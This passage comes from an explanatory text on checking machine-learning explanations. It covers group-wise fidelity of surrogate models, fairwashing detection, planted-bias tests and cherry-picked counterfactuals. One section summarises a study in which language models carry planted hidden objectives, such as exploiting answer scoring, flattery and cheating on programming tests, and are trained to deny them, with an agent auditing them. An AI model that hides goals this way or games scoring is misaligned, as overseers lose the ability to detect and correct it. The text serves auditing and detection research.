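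Some recent measures with similar names don't measure fidelity. The "explanation fairness gap" in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares how well explanations for each group match the words that people marked as reasons, so it measures a gap in plausibility. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model justifies its decision and then justifies the opposite decision about the same case. The more the two texts differ, the higher the score. A fluent model could write two very different justifications without either matching what drove the decision, so this score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

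### Why one group gets worse explanations

An obvious possible cause of poor fidelity for a group is that the group is too small. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by repeating cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, then retraining the decision trees. This mostly made no significant difference, and in one case the gap grew substantially. They had more success with LIME by fitting each linear model twice, with extra weight the second time on the cases the first fit got wrong. For neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained in some cases.

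Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes by simulating data with two groups. They changed one property of the data at a time, trained models and explained the decisions with LIME. These were the largest gaps in fidelity between the groups, all for neural networks:

| Property of the simulated data | Largest gap |
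|---|---|
| The inputs relate to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |
| The training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| One group is rare in the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a relevant input | 1.6 points |

The way an input relates to the outcome can vary from one group to another. In lending, for example, an irregular income may be a warning sign for an employee but normal for someone who runs a business. A neural network can learn a complicated boundary that handles both groups, which gives a simple explanation more room for error. The 27.6-point gap comes from the most extreme setting, however. With a moderate difference between the groups, the same kind of network had a gap of 3.7 points.

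If this is the cause, collecting more applications from self-employed people won't solve the problem. Mhasawade and colleagues found a significant difference of this kind in the income data, where working hours relate to income differently for men and women. When they trained on equal numbers of each, gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained.

They also found that telling the model which group a person belonged to increased the gap when membership was irrelevant to the outcome, as did withholding it when membership mattered. A lender that deletes the group column may therefore get a model that is harder to explain for one of the groups.

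### How many cases a group needs

A sample of 1,000 applications includes only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of applicants. If the stand-in agrees with the model on all 50, the true rate of disagreement in that group could still be about 6%, because a sample of 50 would then contain no disagreements about one time in 20. The general formula is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

for n cases without a disagreement, which is roughly 3/n. To bring the limit down to 1%, the analyst needs about 300 cases.

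The lender can sample 300 applications directly from self-employed people instead of drawing 6,000 random applications to find them. Running both the model and the stand-in on each takes very little computation. To calculate overall fidelity, the analyst then has to weight each group's result by its real share of applicants. The 300 should still be a random sample of the group, since an unrepresentative sample can make any explanation look good (a later section covers samples chosen by an interested party).

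If the explanation disagrees with the model in 25 of a group's 50 cases, the group's true fidelity could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. That is still clearly worse than 98.4%, but it would be hard to tell 92% from 98% with so few cases. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) has a similar problem with a language model that simulates survey answers. One measure of its agreement with the real survey was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, and the researchers treated this only as suggestive because the subgroups were small.

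Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If fidelity is 96% in every group and an analyst checks 20 groups of 50 people, there is a 63% chance that at least one group will appear to have a fidelity of 90% or less. The analyst can guard against this by drawing a new sample from the group that looks worst and measuring its fidelity again.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Lenders often don't record, or may not be allowed to record, the groups that matter most. A model or an explanation can still treat those groups differently if other features predict who belongs to them, as they did for the protected groups in all four datasets that Balagopalan and colleagues studied.

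The best way to start is to label each of the 1,000 applications "agree" or "disagree" and fit a small decision tree that predicts the label from the form's entries. If the tree shows that 25 of the 40 disagreements involve incomes that vary a lot from month to month, the analyst has found the problem without knowing who is self-employed. A tree can also fit noise, so any pattern it shows needs the same test on new applications as a group that merely looks bad.

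*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases that a local explanation fits acceptably, the regions where a global stand-in is unreliable, and where local and global explanations disagree. For example, if the lender's rule implies that debt hardly matters but local explanations for people with irregular incomes are mostly about debt, the rule is probably wrong about those people.

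The analyst can also guess the group from a proxy such as postcode or business expenses, but wrong guesses tend to make the gap look smaller, provided that they are unrelated to the stand-in's errors. Suppose the analyst marks 50 people as self-employed and is right about 30 of them. If those 30 have a fidelity of 50% and the other 20 have 98.4%, the marked group appears to have a fidelity of 69% rather than 50%.

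Fidelity can be equal across individual groups but differ between combinations of them. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups: salaried men, salaried women, self-employed men and self-employed women. If fidelity is 100% for salaried men and self-employed women but 60% for the other two groups, it is exactly 80% for men, women, salaried people and self-employed people. Popoola and Sheppard call this problem "fairness gerrymandering" and describe a measure designed for combined groups. It pulls the estimates for very small groups towards the average, which prevents false alarms. But this could also hide a small group that the explanation describes badly, so the unadjusted numbers should appear next to the adjusted ones.

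### Equal fidelity with a hidden approval gap

A stand-in can have the same fidelity in every group and still misrepresent how the model treats the groups. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The approval gap, which much of the literature calls the demographic parity gap, is then 20 percentage points. The table compares the model with a stand-in on 100 applicants from each group.

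| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 48 | 38 |
| Only the model approves | 12 | 2 |
| Only the stand-in approves | 2 | 12 |
| Both refuse | 38 | 48 |

The stand-in approves 50 people in each group, so it has no approval gap. It also agrees with the model on 86 people in each group, so neither fidelity gap would reveal anything. But most of its errors in group 0 are refusing people the model approved, while most in group 1 are approving people the model refused.

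This kind of table, called a confusion matrix, gives two rates for each group. The true-positive rate is the share of the model's approvals that the stand-in also approves, which is 48/60 = 0.80 in group 0 and 38/40 = 0.95 in group 1. The false-positive rate is the share of the model's refusals that the stand-in approves, which is 2/40 = 0.05 in group 0 and 12/60 = 0.20 in group 1. "True" here means the stand-in matches the model, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

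Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a stand-in changes the approval gap by the difference between its errors in the two groups, where each error is the stand-in's approval rate minus the model's. The stand-in's rate is 10 points too low in group 0 and 10 points too high in group 1, so the 20-point gap disappears. If the rate had been 10 points too low in both groups, the gap would have stayed at 20 points, even though the stand-in would have been wrong just as often.

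High fidelity in every group limits the error in the stand-in's approval gap. The stand-in's approval rate for a group can differ from the model's by at most the share of the group on which the two disagree, so the gap between two groups can be off by at most the sum of their disagreement rates. With 86% fidelity in both groups, that limit is 28 percentage points, which is useless here, but with 98% in both it is 4 points.

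Anyone who has the model's decisions and knows the groups can find the 20-point gap by counting approvals, without the stand-in. A reader who has only the stand-in and its fidelity scores could be misled, because they might reasonably take equal scores as a sign that the stand-in represents both groups equally well.

### Whether a stand-in must understate the gap

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, a 2022 conference paper, work out how the two approval gaps relate to the rates in the confusion matrices. Let a₀ and a₁ be the model's approval rates in the two groups, T₀ and T₁ the true-positive rates, and F₀ and F₁ the false-positive rates. The stand-in approves some people whom the model approves and some whom it refuses, so its approval rate in group 0 is

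a₀T₀ + (1 − a₀)F₀

and the formula for group 1 is the same with the other subscript. The stand-in's approval gap is the difference between the two:

stand-in's gap = a₀T₀ + (1 − a₀)F₀ − a₁T₁ − (1 − a₁)F₁

Replacing T₀ with T₁ + (T₀ − T₁), doing the same for F₀, and collecting terms gives

stand-in's gap = (T₁ − F₁) × model's gap + a₀(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − a₀)(F₀ − F₁)

In the example, the first term is 0.75 × 20 = 15 points. The other two are 0.6 × (−15) = −9 and 0.4 × (−15) = −6, so the stand-in's gap is 0.

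If the rates are the same in both groups, the last two terms vanish and only (T − F) × the model's gap remains. With a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both groups, the stand-in approves 59% of group 0 and 41% of group 1. The model's gap of 20 points shrinks to 18, even without any intent to hide it, because random errors turn some approvals into refusals and some refusals into approvals, which brings both groups' rates closer to 50%. A reader who knows the rates can recover the model's gap by dividing 18 by T − F, which is 0.9.

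A stand-in for an unfair model can reproduce the gap in full, although Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that it always understates the gap to some extent. Suppose a stand-in wrongly refuses 3 people and wrongly approves 3 others out of every 100 in each group. It approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, just as the model does, so the gap is still 20 points, with a fidelity of 94%. The derivation proves that a stand-in with some errors understates the gap whenever its rates are equal across groups. For other stand-ins, Shamsabadi and colleagues assume that the gap is not exaggerated, because a company would have no reason to present an exaggerated one.

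Their warning is still useful in practice. In their experiments, unmanipulated stand-ins were usually somewhat fairer than the model. A slightly smaller gap in the stand-in is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, and equally poor evidence that the model is nearly fair.

### The FRAUD-Detect test

A company can also deliberately produce a stand-in that makes its model look fairer than it is. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that an unfair model can have stand-ins that imitate it closely while appearing considerably fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such stand-ins often remain faithful and still appear fairer for people outside the sample used to build them. Many also remained faithful when the company replaced its model. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity, on a second sample or after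 an update, to reveal a misleading stand-in.

Shamsabadi and colleagues designed a test called FRAUD-Detect, which looks for the lopsided errors in the example above. An auditor needs only the data and decisions of a set of people, such as those who have complained, and the ability to run the stand-in:

1. Run the stand-in on everyone in the set.
2. For each group, compute the true-positive and false-positive rates against the model's decisions, and the corresponding true-negative and false-negative rates.
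3. Compare the two groups' lists of rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
4. Report fairwashing if the divergence is above a chosen threshold.

If C₀ = (T₀, F₀, 1 − F₀, 1 − T₀) and C₁ is the same list for group 1, the formula is

divergence = Σ C₀ᵢ × log(C₀ᵢ / C₁ᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.23 for the stand-in that hides the 20-point gap and 0 for the one that shows it as 18 points.

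Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on data about reoffending (COMPAS, grouped by race), incomes (grouped by sex) and a bank's marketing calls (grouped by age). They used four kinds of model, with logistic regressions and decision trees as stand-ins. In general, the divergence rose as they made the stand-ins look fairer. The table gives the average divergence, plus or minus its reported spread, for decision trees under mild and strong fairwashing. AdaBoost, like a random forest, combines many simple models.

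| Data and model | 5% fairwashing | 50% fairwashing |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, AdaBoost | 0.105 ± 0.035 | 0.206 ± 0.078 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.149 ± 0.040 | 0.227 ± 0.095 |
| Incomes, AdaBoost | 0.128 ± 0.067 | 0.148 ± 0.086 |
| Incomes, random forest | 0.154 ± 0.017 | 0.170 ± 0.024 |
| Marketing, AdaBoost | 0.035 ± 0.022 | 0.034 ± 0.025 |
| Marketing, random forest | 0.048 ± 0.013 | 0.054 ± 0.014 |

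The test clearly detects a difference between the two levels on the COMPAS data, but they are practically indistinguishable on the marketing data. The marketing models had the smallest approval gaps, of 7 to 10 points, so there was less to hide. Divergence values also differ so much between datasets that no single threshold would work for all of them. To learn what divergence is normal, an auditor would have to build some honest stand-ins for the same model, which takes more data or access than the test itself.

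They also asked how fair a company could make its model look if it knew about the test. They searched for the fairest-looking logistic regression that kept high fidelity and stayed below the threshold. For an AdaBoost model on the COMPAS data with an approval gap of 21.4 points, a stand-in with no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 10.7 points.

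Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the test as robust to an informed adversary, but this is true only at low thresholds, and even then the company could hide half of the gap. A threshold as low as 0.1 would also flag many stand-ins that barely differ from honest ones, because the average divergence for the same model and type of stand-in was already 0.101 at 5% fairwashing.

The divergence also doesn't show which way a stand-in distorts the gap between groups. If the two groups' rates in the example are swapped, the stand-in approves 65% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, which exaggerates the gap from 20 points to 30, but the divergence is still 0.23. A stand-in can also have uneven rates because one group is harder to imitate, as in the simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly states that large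 differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable whenever a stand-in is imperfect.

The divergence is therefore better treated as a reason to look at the confusion matrices than as a verdict. The matrices show the direction of the errors and need no threshold, but they need enough cases. If the model approved only 20 people in a group of 50 and the stand-in matched all 20, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be 14%. Small groups are also likely to produce a rate of exactly zero by chance, which can make the divergence infinite.

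### The range of gaps among equally faithful stand-ins

Another check, which doesn't require guessing anyone's intentions, is to find the smallest and largest approval gaps among all the stand-ins of a given type that imitate the model about equally well. Researchers call such a group of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

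Stand-ins with the same fidelity can often give quite different accounts of a model. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) points out that two models that are each wrong about 10% of cases can disagree with each other on up to 20%. Similarly, two stand-ins with 90% fidelity can disagree on 20% of applicants if their errors don't overlap.

The smaller a group is, the more a stand-in can misrepresent its approval rate with little effect on overall fidelity. Suppose the model approves 60% of 950 salaried applicants and 40% of 50 self-employed ones, a gap of 20 points. A stand-in that differs only by approving 10 more of the self-employed has no gap, and its overall fidelity is 99%. If it refused 10 more of them instead, its gap would be 40 points at the same fidelity. A stand-in with 99% fidelity could therefore have any gap from 0 to 40 points. The range for real stand-ins will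 usually be narrower, because a short rule can't single out ten arbitrary people, so the analyst has to compute the range for the type of stand-in that the lender used.

The calculation fixes a minimum fidelity and searches for the stand-ins with the smallest and largest gaps. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* describes ways to find these extremes without listing every model in between. In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues computed the range for logistic regressions that imitated a neural network. The range was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, and fairwashing had also been easier on the income data in their other experiments.

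If the gaps of equally faithful stand-ins range from 17 to 21 points, the lender could hardly have chosen a misleading one, and the gap it reports is a fair guide to the model's. If they range from 2 to 25, the reported gap depends mostly on which stand-in the lender picked, even if it picked honestly, so the analyst should ignore that gap and measure the model's own.

The position of the lender's stand-in within the range is also informative. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that choosing at random among equally accurate models gives a much less fair model than deliberately searching for the fairest. That work is about predictive models rather than stand-ins, and ordinary training isn't a random draw. Still, a stand-in at the very bottom of a wide range is unlikely to be there by accident, and the lender should have to explain how it was chosen.

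The range should come with the minimum fidelity in each group as well as overall. Requiring 95% overall would allow the example stand-in with 10 extra approvals, whose fidelity for the self-employed is only 80%. Requiring 95% in both groups would exclude it and guarantee that no stand-in in the set misstates the approval gap by more than 10 points. A stand-in that gets approval rates right can still be wrong about other comparisons, such as how often the model refuses people in each group who would have repaid. Checking that comparison requires repayment data, which a lender usually doesn't have for the people it refused.

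## Planting a known bias to see whether the explanation shows it

Comparing a stand-in with the model group by group can reveal a distorted explanation, but it doesn't show whether a manager reading the explanation would notice a bias. The lender can test this by building a model with a known bias, explaining it in the usual way and counting how many readers find the bias. This is a positive control, like giving a laboratory a blood sample known to contain a virus before trusting its negative results.

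Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor substitute for planting a known bias. Test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut still scores well (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

### Running the test

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its explanations would reveal a bias against self-employed people. The test has six steps:

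1. Write down which answers will count as finding the bias.
2. Train two copies of the model. For the biased copy, change the past decisions so that nearly every self-employed applicant was refused. For the comparison copy, shuffle the "type of employment" entry among applicants so that it carries no information.
3. Check that only the first copy relies on type of employment.
4. Explain both copies with the usual method and the usual number of items.
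5. Give each reader the explanations of one copy, without saying which it is or mentioning a planted bias. Ask what the model relies on and whether it is fit for use.
6. Count how many readers of each copy report the bias.

For the third step, the analyst can use a score from the experiments on images described below:

reliance = share of approved salaried applicants whom the model refuses once "salaried" becomes "self-employed"

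In those experiments, a model counted as biased if its score was above 0.85 and clean if its score was below 0.1. Without this check, nobody could tell whether readers missed the bias or the model never learned it.

A scoring rule can replace the readers, for example by counting the bias as detected whenever "self-employed" is among the three listed features. This is much cheaper, but it doesn't test whether people would notice the bias.

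### A detection rate and its false-alarm rate

Suppose 40 people read about each copy, and 24 report a bias against the self-employed in the biased copy, while 10 report one in the comparison copy. The detection rate is then 60% and the false-alarm rate is 25%.

The reliability of a report of bias also depends on how common the bias is. If 100 of 1,000 models have it, readers would correctly flag 60 of them and wrongly flag 225 of the other 900. Only 60 of the 285 flagged models, or 21%, would be biased. Of the 715 models that readers pass, 40 would be biased, so finding no bias lowers its probability only from 10% to 5.6%.

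With 40 readers, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 75%, so small differences between two kinds of explanation are weak evidence that one reveals the bias better.

### Planted signals in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

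The researchers explained the model's decisions with 15 kinds of heatmap, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most, and compared each with an ideal map that marked only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. So most of the methods revealed the bias to some extent.

Readers made only partial use of the explanations. In a study of dog-breed classifiers, 54 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings of a model that relied on backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but they didn't firmly reject the model. They were much harsher on a model trained with wrong labels, mainly because they could see its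 wrong predictions.

In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) looked at readers who don't know what to search for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, such as hands of children before puberty. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. Each cell gives the biased model's result first, then the clean model's.

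| Heatmap method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag even when the model ignores it. For dogs, the gradient method even came closer to the ideal map on the clean model than on the biased one. The test therefore needs a comparison model, because the heatmaps seem to detect the tag quite well when only the biased model is tested. The methods did even worse with the blurred background, which has no obvious visible mark.

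If the reader doesn't know about the tag, the pictures she inspects may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the two models' heatmaps for untagged pictures and concluded that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal. Their results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42. That is roughly what they call weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But a reader with only one model has no clean copy to compare it with, and she couldn't tell from an odd-looking heatmap that a hospital tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanations when the signal is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

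The lender's prototypes have the same limitation. Six customers chosen at random will usually include nobody who is self-employed, and readers of a sheet without one could only guess at the bias.

### Planted signals in example-based explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations that show the training pictures estimated to have most influenced the model's error on a given test picture. When the test picture had a tag, more of these training pictures had tags for a biased model than for an unbiased one, so the examples contained evidence of the shortcut. But someone had to choose a tagged test picture and notice what the examples had in common. A reader who checked only that the examples belonged to the right class could even be reassured about the biased model.

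A third kind of explanation, TCAV, scores how much a class depends on concepts that the user chooses. When someone tested for the planted signal, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Scores for ordinary medical concepts alone did not reveal the planted signal.

In the final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated dog-breed classifiers. Some were warned about possible misleading signals and others were not. These were the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend":

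| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Biased, no warning | Clean, warning | Biased, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Readers who saw training pictures gave the same median rating to every model, so the examples apparently didn't help them tell the biased model from the clean one. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the rating of the biased model by a point even without a warning, but only readers given both concept scores and a warning rated it below the midpoint. Median ratings don't measure the detection rate, which is how many people would have named the signal.

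*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which a training picture showed the bias better than a heatmap of the test picture. The training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner but the test pictures didn't, so the model mistook many of the test sheep for cows. A heatmap of one such sheep mostly highlighted the animal, because the picture had no square to highlight. A map of the region that mattered in the most influential training picture highlighted the red square. Marking the relevant part of each example may therefore matter as much as choosing the right example.

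### Planting a bias at several strengths

An explanation might reveal that a model depends completely on a shortcut but miss a moderate dependence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) therefore planted a shortcut at 11 strengths, from 0% to 100%, and checked whether the importance scores for real concepts changed as the model came to rely on the shortcut instead. The scores from its own method tracked the shortcut's effect on accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 on pictures of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of three versions of an earlier method, PCBM, tracked it reliably on both sets of pictures. Each correlation rests on only 11 points, but the lender could usefully copy the design because it can show how strong a bias must be before the explanation changes.

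*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for a known bias among the concepts inside an image model, then suppresses the concepts linked to it. On two of three standard datasets, this substantially improved accuracy for the group on which the model had been least accurate. Such an improvement is better evidence that the concepts influenced the model's predictions than a convincing label would be.

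### Readers who trusted a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much trust an incomplete explanation can create. They surveyed 47 law students about which features a model for bail decisions should use. All of them objected most to race and gender, and the most wanted features were previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the most wanted features, and wrote three short sets of rules that imitated it.

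Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with both the unwanted and wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

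Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The explanations misled students despite their high fidelity, because other features can stand in for race and gender. Students were also misled when warned that the rules showed only correlations. Of six other students who could ask for explanations broken down by features such as race, only one trusted the model.

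Lakkaraju and Bastani chose their rules to mislead, much like the stand-ins in the previous section that were chosen to look fair. Feature lists can also be made to mislead. Popoola and Sheppard note that researchers have made LIME and SHAP report harmless features for models that discriminate.

Accurate information can also create misplaced trust. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy of 93.7% sounds high, but predicting that everyone would pass would have scored 94.8%.

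All 83 participants saw eight candidates and the model's predictions. The first group saw little else, the second also saw accuracy figures, and the third saw charts and three similar past candidates as well. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two, and reported more trust than the first group. Nobody fully identified the rule, so the true detection rate is probably below 4%.

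Correll and colleagues deliberately labelled the similar candidates with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. A Black man who had passed therefore appeared as a pass, although the model would have predicted a fail. Prototypes and other examples meant to explain a model should always include the model's prediction for each one.

These two studies had no fair model for comparison, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues included one in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a series of surveys with 818 people. Their biased loan model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw eight applicants, including a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but got different decisions.

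People perceived more bias in the biased model than in the fair one, but the difference was only 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person judging the biased model would give a higher bias score than one judging the fair model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores didn't differ between models. Some people called even the fair model discriminatory just because it used sex and age as inputs.

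The display affected perceived bias almost as much as the model's actual bias did. Kaufman and colleagues explained the biased model in two ways, one simplified and the other with extra graphs of how the output would change with each input. People perceived 0.27 standard deviations less bias with the extra graphs, although they understood the model about equally well. The lender should therefore test the exact sheet that managers will see, since a good result for the same numbers in another layout may not apply.

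### Searching language models for planted behaviour

Language models allow a harder version of the test, because their trainers can also teach them to deny the planted behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to do the searching.

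The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

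With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoder features hardly helped on average, but in one case they raised the agent's success at finding the model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. The features it saw were related to regulation and criticism of government. Other tools did even better on the same model, with success in up to 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

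Traces of the training data were more useful than internal features. The best tool had a second AI write the beginnings of many texts for the model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. One model, which had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs.

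The advantage depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Continuing texts worked in 86.6% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These success rates don't account for false alarms, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Some tools clearly produced false leads. One that pushed the model's activations towards honesty often made the model describe faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Anyone using such an agent should also run it on an unaltered model and count how often it reports the same behaviour.

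### From planted biases to natural ones

A planted bias can be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, whereas a natural bias may be more spread out.

A planted bias can also be unrealistically hard to find if the training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a planted rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked to explain their answers, so a test of their explanations would fail for a reason unrelated to the bias. Across 19 other models, a simple method of reading words from the activations worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

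Wang and colleagues also planted biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis or giving Asian patients lower doses. They checked each bias on pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's group. To limit damage, they recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then averaging the biased model's weights with the original's:

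final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

A lower q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the bias. Trying several values gives the tester biases of different strengths.

According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Failure to find a planted bias probably generalises better than success. Readers who miss a strong, simple bias are unlikely to find a weaker one of the same kind, but if they find it, the lender has learned only about biases that are similarly strong, visible and common. For instance, Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A hospital tag is a poor model for that case, because reliance on the scanner is more like reliance on the blurred background, which most methods missed.

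Explanations sometimes reveal natural shortcuts. Dreyer and colleagues used the PCX prototypes described earlier to find that networks had learned to associate dogs with tennis balls and white wolves with fences. But nobody knows how many other shortcuts those networks use, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these discoveries.

A tester who already suspects a specific shortcut can make a similar comparison without planting a bias. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, using cases where the suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer. Suppose the tester suspects that a model treats the word "budget" as a sign of a negative film review. If the model labels 30% of positive reviews containing "budget" as negative, but only 8% of those without it, it may be relying on the word. Reviews that mention budgets could also be harder to classify for other reasons, so the next step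 is to change the word and run the model again.

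## Judging examples and explanations chosen by an interested party

Planting a bias tests an explanation method, but outsiders usually see only the explanations the lender chooses to release. The lender may have picked the six customers on the manager's sheet because they make the model look good. It may also have given a refused applicant one valid reason and withheld another. How much an outsider can check depends on whether she has only the explanation or can also query the model, inspect the procedure that produced the explanation, or see the full data.

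### With only the explanation

Suppose the lender gives a journalist ten approved customers and tells her that it drew them at random from many thousands. None of them is self-employed. If 5% of all approved customers are self-employed, the chance of this comes from a simple formula:

chance that a group is missing = (1 − group's share of the data)^(number of examples)

The chance that ten randomly drawn examples would all miss the group is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so its absence doesn't show that the lender chose them selectively. For 100 examples, the chance is about 0.6%, and the journalist would have good grounds to doubt that the lender drew them at random. The chance drops below 5% at 59 examples for a group of this size, and at 299 for a group that makes up 1% of customers.

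The journalist has to get the 5% figure from another source, because she can't work it out from the list. She should also ask how many samples the lender drew. A lender that draws 117 random samples of 100 customers has an even chance of getting at least one with no self-employed customers, and it could truthfully say that it drew that sample at random.

A list can also include a group and still make the model look better than it is. For example, the lender might refuse 60% of self-employed applicants, yet present a supposedly random list on which all eight self-employed applicants got their loans. If those eight had been chosen at random, the chance of that would be 0.4^8, or less than 0.1%.

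These calculations don't work for prototypes, because nobody claims that prototypes are chosen at random. In the earlier two-group example, MMD-critic picks nothing from the 5% group until the eleventh prototype, whoever runs it. A better test is whether the lender's stated method produces the six customers on the sheet, but checking that takes more access.

A lender can explain a single refusal with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant what change to her application would have led to approval. There are usually many such changes. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues imagine a lender called Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the model would also have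 accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have told her about gender.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's models and methods could have produced one that the provider's own rule ranks higher. The rule must also break ties. Cherry-picking is therefore dishonest by the provider's own standard, so people don't have to agree on what makes an explanation good. But someone checking the explanation can't show that it was cherry-picked without knowing the rule and at least one explanation that it ranks higher. If they know nothing about the model, the method or the rule, they can neither find a higher-ranked explanation nor rule one out.

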